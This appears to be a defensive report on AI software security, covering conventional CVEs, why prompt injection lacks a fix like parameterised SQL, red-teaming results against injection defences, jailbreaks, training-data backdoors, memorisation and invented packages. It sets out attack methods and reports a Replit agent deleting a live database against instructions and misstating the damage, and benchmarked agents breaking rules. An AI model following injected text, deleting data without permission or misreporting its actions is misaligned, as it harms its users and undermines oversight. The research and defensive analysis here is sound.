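Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-6587 litellm*, an entry in the security company's database, rates the flaw's severity as high and lists all LiteLLM versions before 1.44.8 as vulnerable. It also lists an EPSS score, the estimated probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, of about 80%, which is higher than for 99% of other vulnerabilities.

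To prevent such attacks, the operator should decide where requests go. If callers need some choice, the software should check their destination against a list of approved addresses and attach a key only when the request is going to the provider that issued it. An organisation that has leaked a key must also cancel it and get a new one, because updating LiteLLM doesn't stop a stolen copy from working.

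### Unsafe loading of model files

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file can specify code to run when it is loaded, so loading a model from an untrusted source can run malicious code.

CVE-2024-12029 is a flaw of this kind in InvokeAI, a program that generates images. InvokeAI has an interface that lets other software install models in it. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-12029 Detail* (2025), versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2 opened the installed files with PyTorch's loading function without validating them first. Any code hidden in a file would run as soon as the file was opened.

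OSV's *CVE-2024-12029* (2025) scores the flaw 9.8 because an attacker can exploit it without logging in or relying on a user to do anything. The Trax flaw in Transformers can be exploited only if someone converts a malicious file.

InvokeAI's developers fixed the flaw in version 5.4.3. The general remedy is to store models in a format that can hold only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, or to make the loading function reject everything else, as recent versions of PyTorch do by default.

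These measures stop a file from specifying code to run, but the software that reads the file may still have bugs. Wang and colleagues count six cases in which a malformed model file could crash a program or corrupt its memory. In one, the ggml library used a name from the file without checking that it had read the name successfully. This is also a conventional flaw, and adding the check fixes it.

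### Resource exhaustion

Some attacks only keep a program too busy to serve other users. CVE-2025-5197, a flaw in the Transformers library, allowed this kind of attack. It was in a function that renames the parts of a model when someone converts the model from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, to PyTorch. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5197* (2025) traces the flaw to a regular expression, a pattern for searching text.

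The pattern matches a slash, some characters, three underscores, more characters and a closing slash. A crafted name can contain many places where the three underscores could match but no closing slash. The program tries each place in turn, each time scanning the rest of the name for the closing slash. Doubling the length of the name roughly quadruples the work, so a very long name can tie up a processor.

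Developers can fix this by rewriting the pattern so the program doesn't have to retry, or by splitting the name at its slashes without using a pattern. Limits on input length and on the time allowed for each job protect against similar mistakes that nobody has found yet. The Transformers developers fixed this flaw in version 4.53.0.

A small mistake in Transformers can affect many other programs. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies among 13,486 LLM-related packages and found that more than 1,300 rely on Transformers directly or indirectly. Probably far fewer of these are at risk, because a package is vulnerable only if it uses the conversion function on names that an outsider can control.

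Applications that use language models can also run out of resources without a badly written pattern, because even an ordinary request takes a lot of computing. Shifat and colleagues classify 17 of their 100 advisories as uncontrolled consumption, a category that includes running up someone else's bill. The usual defence is to limit how much each user can request and spend, as with any expensive online service.

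### Missing authentication and stolen credentials

Ollama has no built-in authentication. This is reasonable when someone installs it directly on a computer, because only programs on that computer can reach it. But the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a system for packaging software, open it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same so that they can connect from elsewhere. If no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then use the server's models, delete them or download new ones without having to exploit a bug.

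Xu and colleagues found 10,473 such servers on the first day of their study and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, more than a quarter of them on only one day. This turnover may explain why published totals vary so much. FOFA listed 100,706 Ollama services when Wang and colleagues searched it, but only 8,103 responded.

An operator can fix the problem by closing the port or by putting a server that requires a login in front of Ollama, but reaching thousands of operators is harder. Xu and colleagues suggest safer default settings and warnings from cloud companies to their customers, since ten hosting providers account for 46.7% of the exposure they observed.

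Large AI companies make the same mistake. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek fixed the problem by restricting access after Wiz reported it, and changing the model's behavior would not have helped.

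Authentication doesn't help much if an attacker steals the credentials. The sales-software firm Salesloft owns Drift, a chat assistant for company websites. Drift's customers could connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held a token that let it access the other service without a password.

In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The attack did not require tricking the chatbot. Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers then searched the data for more passwords and keys. Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

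Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and companies had to change any passwords they had kept in their Salesforce records. The theft would have been less useful if the tokens had expired quickly and given access to only a few records. An alarm on unusually large exports might have stopped it sooner.

### What AI deployment changes

Conventional flaws in AI software are fixed the same way as in other software, but running AI may make some of them more likely or more expensive. Some of the suggested reasons for this have better evidence than others.

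Hurried release is the most popular explanation for these flaws and the hardest to test. Wang and colleagues observe that many of the tools began as aids to local experiments and lack the access controls a public service needs. Cloud companies now offer some of these tools as one-click installations. But neither scan of public servers included non-AI software for comparison, so it is unclear whether people who run AI tools are more careless than those who run other software. Liu and colleagues did compare the packages that language-model projects use with Python packages in general. Half of the vulnerabilities in the packages used by language-model projects went undisclosed for more than 56 months, against 39 months for Python packages in general. Many of those flaws must be older than the current AI boom, so the long delay is poor evidence of a recent rush.

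There is stronger evidence that new kinds of file give developers more places to make conventional mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' data, 54 of the 529 flaws come from the handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources. A company that bars staff from running unknown programs may still let them download unknown models, because it assumes a model is only data.

Language models often run on graphics processors that are expensive to buy or rent. Intruders can use these processors or sell access to them, which gives them a reason to break into even servers that hold no secrets. Wang and colleagues found 17,180 combinations of a public service and a known flaw that put such processors at risk. However, many exposed servers may be less attractive to attackers than this suggests. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often on open Ollama servers was only 271 megabytes,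 small enough to run on a laptop. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day, though this doesn't prove that those servers have weak hardware.

The LiteLLM and Drift cases became serious because one program held keys to many others. Other software that connects business systems has the same problem, but an assistant becomes more useful with every system it can reach, so its owner always has a reason to add another key. Giving each application its own key, with its own permissions and spending limit, keeps one stolen key from exposing everything. It also lets the owner cancel that key without shutting down the other applications.

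## Prompt injection, and why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

The common conventional flaws in AI software have fixes that a programmer can write once and rely on. Prompt injection and SQL injection start from the same programming habit, but only SQL injection has such a fix.

### The same habit in a query and a prompt

Suppose the shop's order search builds its database query by joining strings:

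```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + order_number + "'"
```

In the cracked kettle example, the application queries the database for order 4821. The customer supplies the order number, and only a pair of quotation marks separates it from the developer's SQL. If the customer's text also contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the value and the rest of the text as part of the command. A doctored order number can therefore return every customer's records.

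The repair is a parameterised query:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?", [order_number])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database engine works out the structure of the command without looking at the order number, so nothing in the number can change that structure. If a customer submits SQL, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none. David C stresses that this holds regardless of the input, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might write.

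The guarantee covers values but not, for example, table names, and it doesn't ensure that the customer is allowed to see order 4821. A programmer can also forget to parameterize a query. But where the guarantee applies, it holds for every possible input, and a reviewer can confirm that by reading one line of code.

Now suppose the shop uses a model to sort its email:

```
prompt = "Say whether this customer is asking for a refund.\n\nEmail: " + email
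```

The developer wrote the first sentence of the prompt, and a stranger wrote the rest. If the email includes an instruction to report that a manager has already approved the refund, the model may follow it.

A developer can approximate SQL's question mark placeholder by putting the instruction in a system message and the email in a separate message. The software can also strip out anything in the email that imitates the markers between messages, so a customer can't forge the end of one message and the start of another. This guarantees where the boundaries appear in the token sequence, but how the model treats the words on either side depends on its training. No setting guarantees that the email's words won't affect what the model does next.

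### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

David C wrote the agency's December 2025 post after noticing that many security professionals with a background in web applications assumed prompt injection and SQL injection were conceptually similar. People who believe that will expect prompt injection to have a fix too, and may build applications as if they already had one.

A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. SQL injection causes the engine to treat an attacker's data as an instruction, and a parameterised query prevents this by keeping the two separate. David C sees the same pattern in cross-site scripting and in buffer overflows, where an attacker's data overruns the memory set aside for it. In each case, the right fix removes the underlying confusion between data and instructions.

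The next premise is that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the most likely next token from all the text so far, whether the developer or the customer wrote it. Developers can train the model to prioritize real instructions, mark untrusted text, or try to detect attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. They encourage separation but don't enforce it, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

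David C therefore suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as code injection. The fix for an ordinary confused deputy is to check who is making the request, but a model can't do this reliably because it has to infer whose request it is serving from text that the attacker helped write.

The risk from an assistant therefore depends mainly on what its tools can do. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to those tools, and to rely mainly on limits outside the model. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and buyers should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Attackers usually have to refine an attack by trial and error, so logs that show a run of failed tool calls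 can reveal an attack in progress.

The agency was less sure of this in 2023. That August, David C wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that there were "as yet" no surefire mitigations. The post mentioned SQL injection only as an example of a classical attack that engineers knew how to solve. It also compared language models to beta software, which suggests that they will one day be finished. By December 2025, David C thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection.

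The agency also changed its definition of prompt injection. Another of its 2023 posts, quoted in Professional Security, describes prompt injection as a user creating an input to make a model misbehave. In the 2025 definition, the fault begins with developers, who combine their instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if there were a robust boundary between the two. The newer definition fits indirect injection better, since the user is often the victim. The August 2023 post already included such a case, in which an attacker hides instructions in the reference of a bank transaction and the account holder triggers them by asking an assistant about the month's spending.

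The main advice hardly changed. Both posts tell organisations to design the system around the worst that the application could do.

### Does the argument work?

The premises about databases and next tokens are both true, but the second proves less than it appears to. A model that has seen enough examples of assistants ignoring orders in emails will predict that the assistant ignores them, and predicting tokens doesn't prevent it from learning this very well. The second premise does show that the model has to learn the separation between instructions and data. Nobody can inspect a model's weights and confirm that this learned separation will hold for every possible email.

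Another reason for pessimism has little to do with tokens. A database never has to act on a value, but a support assistant has to act on what an email says, because a complaint about a cracked kettle is supposed to lead to a refund. The developer therefore can't tell the model to ignore the email. Some of the text should influence what the model does and the rest should not, and telling which is which depends on what the text means.

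*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an attack on a model whose job was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The attackers wanted it to sort spam instead. Their text redefined the task so that judging the sentiment became a step towards deciding what was spam, without telling the model to drop its original task.

How far training and filtering can make up for the missing guarantee is therefore something to measure.

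### Three defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers train models to rank system prompts above user messages and tool output. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenAI's version of this the instruction hierarchy. StruQ, a research system, is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for prompts. It puts trusted and untrusted text in separate slots and trains the model to take instructions only from the trusted slot.

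Marking untrusted input requires no model training. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, which it uses along with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

A detector is usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and flags likely attacks. Some detectors, such as MELON, work more indirectly. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request on the second run with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from something the tools returned and not from the user.

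Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks. They thought researchers had been testing such defences with attacks that were too weak, often a fixed list of old ones. In their own attacks, a program repeatedly proposed malicious text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write better versions. In some tests a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, and in others the attacking model learned from its scores. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

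The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
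| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate slots | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The StruQ result bears most directly on the comparison with SQL. The attacking program could write only in the data slot, yet its attacks succeeded in every case tested, typically using ordinary prose that read like a system prompt. The model followed instructions in the data slot even though the separation between slots was intact.

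One attack got past sandwiching, which repeats the user's request to the model, by presenting the malicious steps as a prerequisite for that request. An attack that got past the Protect AI detector looked like a dull note about company policy. A detector strict enough to catch such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

These percentages don't predict how often criminals will succeed, because Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, let the attacking program see the detector's confidence score after each try. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of them. They still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But the results do discredit the 1% figure, because anyone who relied on it would have badly misjudged a determined attacker. On a selected subset of scenarios,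 the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues also drew on earlier work in image recognition, where training against old attacks had failed. Only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful robustness. OpenAI has since tried this approach with language models on a very large scale.

### What developers measured in 2026

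Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In a typical exercise, a defender works on a realistic task, such as handling email, and GPT-Red can rewrite one piece of untrusted content, such as the body of a message. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. GPT-Red is rewarded if the defender does the harmful thing. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. As each side improves, the other trains against a stronger opponent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

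The training helped a great deal. One kind of attack imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. According to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK, this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. In a simulated contest that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

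GPT-5.6 had more trouble resisting unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on whole classes of strong attacks and types of task that they had held back, and it resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts. They call robustness "far from solved".

Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, now succeed much less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates against Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, and cautions that neither is the probability of a breach in a real product. We would expect this gap if the hard part is using a text without obeying instructions in it, but the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

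Developers' own tests may understate their models' vulnerability, so the public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan are a useful check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it out of its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

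Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would often lack, but they had only a single turn. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of attacks that worked.

Gray Swan keeps repeating the exercise with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Developers now test new models on attacks collected in those rounds, but results can be compared only between models tested on the same set of attacks.

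| Model | Attacks from | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Early 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Early 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early 2026 and April | | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early 2026 and April | | 8.5% | OpenAI |

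The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attacks matters. The rest of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows this too, reporting that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests. That figure is an average over single tries at a different set of attacks, so it doesn't contradict the 8.5%, but the two figures, read separately, would give very different impressions of the model.

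How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering several model families, gives a less favorable estimate. On average, a language model judged the agent compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much lower rate, 3.2%, only because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, which gave the attacks less chance to succeed.

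### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. For a parameterised query, *p* is zero, so repeated attempts do not raise the chance of success.

The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent, and the measurements don't fit it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model failed against a set of strong attacks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

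The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 1%. But after 500 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have broken about half of them, and further attempts won't break the rest.

In the coding tests in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, about a third of them. That is fewer than the 27 or so expected if every scenario had been equally vulnerable. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

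The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. The adaptive attacks worked because the attackers learned from their failed attempts.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If 0.2% of such emails worked, the attacker could expect two successes. If the inboxes all use the same model, the outcomes may not be independent. The average would still be two, but the email could fail everywhere or succeed in many inboxes at once.

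Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts in each. If those 1,290 attempts were independent, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested. About 6,000 attempts failed in another trial, and Willison (2026) likewise cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

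### The case for accepting the risk

The best argument against the agency's pessimism is how quickly models are improving. On the same attacks, Astra's failure rate within 15 attempts is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Anthropic's coding tests, with extended reasoning turned off, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 17.44% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Opus 5. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection since naming it, now thinks training makes attacks much harder.

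The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further, based on the perfect score in the browser tests, but that score owes a lot to the safeguards around the model. These scan what tools return and use a classifier to block dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios when it used extended reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios without the safeguards, and it also had a perfect score with them. The perfect score is good news for the product's users, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned to separate instructions from data.

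An application may be able to tolerate a low rate of successful prompt injection. Suppose 0.2% of malicious emails trick the shop's assistant into a refund, and code caps refunds at £50. The shop then loses at most 10p per malicious email on average, and it can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. Many shops lose more than that to ordinary dishonesty. If the assistant could export the whole customer database, the same 0.2% would be intolerable, because a single success could expose every customer's data and nobody could undo it. Similarly, Willison still advises against deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible harm.

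Human deputies can be confused too. Employees pay false invoices and give passwords to callers who claim to be from the IT department, yet companies still employ them and use spending limits and second signatures to contain the damage. In 2023 David C suggested that testers might need to borrow methods from social engineering, the practice of tricking people. It is fair to ask why a business that can tolerate an occasionally fooled clerk should hold a model to the standard of a database.

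Tricking a model differs from tricking a human clerk partly because an attacker can rehearse on a model. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of it to practise on. After testing many messages there, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator to the real machine and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An attacker can't practise on a copy of a particular clerk, and a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next. Dziemian and colleagues, by contrast, found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. If a company replaces a hundred clerks with one model, each decision may be safer than before, but an attack that works on the model once may work everywhere the company uses it.

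## Other failures that originate in the model

Models can fail in ways other than obeying instructions in a stranger's email. Users persuade chatbots to answer questions that developers trained them to refuse. Training data can contain hidden triggers, and models can reveal private text, refer to software that doesn't exist, or do damage during an ordinary task. Some of these failures involve no attacker, so it isn't obvious that they are security failures.

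### Jailbreaks

Training a chatbot to refuse a request makes refusal more likely but doesn't delete what the model learned about the subject. A jailbreaker looks for wording that makes the model more likely to answer, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or writing it in a language that was rare in the refusal training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that changing the script or formatting can get a request past a separate filter without altering its meaning.

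The term "jailbreak" comes from phones, where people exploit a bug in the operating system to install software that the phone's maker forbids. Once the maker patches the bug, that jailbreak stops working on updated phones. A model's refusal doesn't depend on any one line of code, so there is no equivalent bug to patch. As with prompt injection, training a model against known attacks doesn't prove that other wordings will fail.

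Jailbreaking a phone gives someone control of the device, while jailbreaking a chatbot without tools yields only text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider this the most important distinction among such attacks, because the same jailbreak in an agent can lead to a command that reads, writes or sends something.

The best current defence is to use classifiers to check both the request and the model's reply. In a test Anthropic reported in January 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then ran a public challenge, in which four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. The levels concerned chemical weapons, and a classifier is easier to build for one narrow subject than for every subject a developer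 might want a chatbot to avoid.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data can influence what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, the documents pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this association as it would any other pattern in its data. It then behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt, so the developer's tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

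People also speak of poisoning when an attacker tampers with the documents that an assistant retrieves or the memories it saves. The application's operator can undo this kind of poisoning by deleting the bad entry, but can't remove a pattern that the model learned in training that way.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a trigger that made the model write gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

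The experiment suggests that somebody with a few websites might be able to poison a large model. Many people had assumed this would be very hard because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. Kim and colleagues, for example, place model poisoning among attacks by someone with access to an agent's internals, which they regard as severe but less practical. In the experiment, however, the poisoned documents went straight into the training data, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for subtler behaviour or for the much larger models that companies sell.

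The nearest conventional counterpart is a backdoor in a software library. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Other engineers could then read the code, work out what it did and revert to a clean version. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a trigger, and a developer who suspects one may have to retrain the model.

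Developers therefore try to keep poisoned text out of training data. They record where documents came from, remove duplicates and scan for suspicious patterns. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend cryptographic signatures on model files. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since its publisher signed it, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that learned from poisoned data.

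### Memorised text and text in the prompt

A model can reveal private text from its training data or from its current prompt, and the two leaks need largely different remedies. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about complaints like theirs, and the reply quotes a staff note naming another customer. The developer can prevent this completely by limiting the search to documents this customer is allowed to see. This is ordinary access control, so the flaw is conventional even though the model wrote the reply.

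Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating system prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover. A password in a system prompt is much like one in a web page's source code, and the developer should move it somewhere else.

Memorised text is harder to deal with. A model is trained to predict its data, and it can end up storing near-copies of passages that are rare or appear many times. The nearest counterpart in conventional security is a database that releases records to the wrong people. An administrator can find and delete a database record, but a memorised passage has no single location in the model, and the weights that reproduce it also affect its other outputs.

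Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Without any jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. All four models are now old, and a famous novel appears many times in training data, so we can't infer from these figures how likely a model is to reveal a phone number that appeared there once.

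Removing duplicates and personal details before training reduces memorisation. Differential privacy goes further by adding noise during training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one passage can affect the model. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way, and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. The guarantee covers only single passages of about a thousand tokens, so the model could still reveal a fact that appears in many documents. Differential privacy is nearer to a real fix than anything available for jailbreaks, but VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few developers would accept such a loss of ability in a leading model.

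### Invented packages

A model generates plausible text, so it may name things that don't exist. Often this is only a quality problem. One case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, involves a $439,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. Academics reportedly found invented references in it. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and gave a partial refund.

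An invented name becomes a security problem when software acts on it. Programmers install packages of other people's code by name from public registries, where almost anyone can publish. If a coding model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. The next programmer or agent to follow the recommendation will install it.

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for someone to make a typing error, a trick known as typosquatting. When a model invents package names, an attacker can instead ask that model thousands of programming questions, note which nonexistent packages come up repeatedly, and register those.

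In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to an invented name, 43% of the invented names came up in all ten repetitions. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones can often search a package registry before answering and probably do better.

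Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the invented name. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models often invented, and it had over 30,000 downloads in about three months. Some of those came from automated scanners, but Lanyado also found instructions to install the package in one of Alibaba's code repositories.

The best mitigation is to let programmers and agents install only from a list of approved packages, or at least to refuse packages published in the last few weeks. Neither measure makes the model more accurate. Spracklen and colleagues used extra training to reduce how often one model invented packages by about four-fifths, but the model then wrote worse code.

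### Harmful actions that nobody asked for

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin was able to restore the data.

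Nobody had tampered with the agent's input. An agent turns a short instruction into many actions, and at each step the model produces whatever its training makes likely in that situation. It may misread the state of the system, or give an hour-old instruction less weight than a new error message. Training that rewards finished tasks can also favour actions that get around an obstacle, even one that someone put there on purpose.

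People make similar mistakes. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database while trying to repair a copy of it. An engineer who notices such a mistake will usually stop, but an agent may carry on, and faster than a person could.

How often agents break rules depends heavily on the model and the task. Li, Fung and colleagues published a benchmark in December 2025 that gave agents 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking a rule, such as one against falsifying data. Nine of the 12 models broke rules in between 30% and 50% of cases, while the best did so in 1.3% and the worst in 71.4%. Agents doing routine work should misbehave much less often, since these tasks were designed to reward rule-breaking, but the spread between models shows that training matters.

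No developer has eliminated the problem through training, so the most dependable mitigation is to restrict what an agent can do by mistake. After Lemkin's complaint, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete the live one, even if it misreads its instructions.

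### Security, safety and reliability

Security protects systems and data from uses that their owners have not permitted. Safety means preventing harm to people, whatever the cause, and reliability means that a product does its job. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate safety from the traditional security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they list "policy bypass" under safety. But one event can be a failure of security, safety and reliability at once, and people disagree about what makes something a security failure. Some might require an adversary, others damage to a protected asset or a broken policy.

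| Case | Adversary? | Protected asset harmed? | Policy broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a public chatbot | Yes | Not if the answer is already public | Yes, the maker's content rules |
| A user extracts a system prompt | Yes | Only if it contains something sensitive | Only if someone declared it confidential |
| An agent deletes a live database by mistake | No | Yes | Yes, if its owner had forbidden changes |

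Requiring an adversary for a security failure has odd results. A company that accidentally lost its only customer records would not have had a security failure, but a chatbot that repeated information available in any library to an adversary would. Established definitions don't require an adversary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define an attack as an adversary's intentional act, but they allow that a vulnerability can be "accidentally triggered". US federal law defines information security as protection against unauthorised access, disclosure, modification and the like, without specifying who is responsible.

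Looking at the asset at risk better explains when a leaked system prompt matters. If the shop's prompt tells the model to be polite and refund no more than £50, and code enforces the limit, a leak does the shop almost no harm. If the prompt contains the password to the order database, the leak is serious. But damage to an asset isn't enough to make a failure a security problem. A worn-out disk also destroys records, and most engineers would call that a reliability problem.

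Violating a policy isn't enough to make a failure a security problem either, because a policy can cover anything. The shop might forbid its assistant to use slang, for example, but using slang wouldn't be a security problem.

The most workable answer combines the last two by defining a security failure as accessing, disclosing, altering or disrupting a protected asset without its owner's authorisation. By this definition, a jailbroken public chatbot is usually a safety failure. A developer could reply that instructions for making a chemical weapon are a protected asset, and that refusals control access to them. That argument is fair for the few subjects where the model's help would make a real difference, but not for most of what chatbots refuse.

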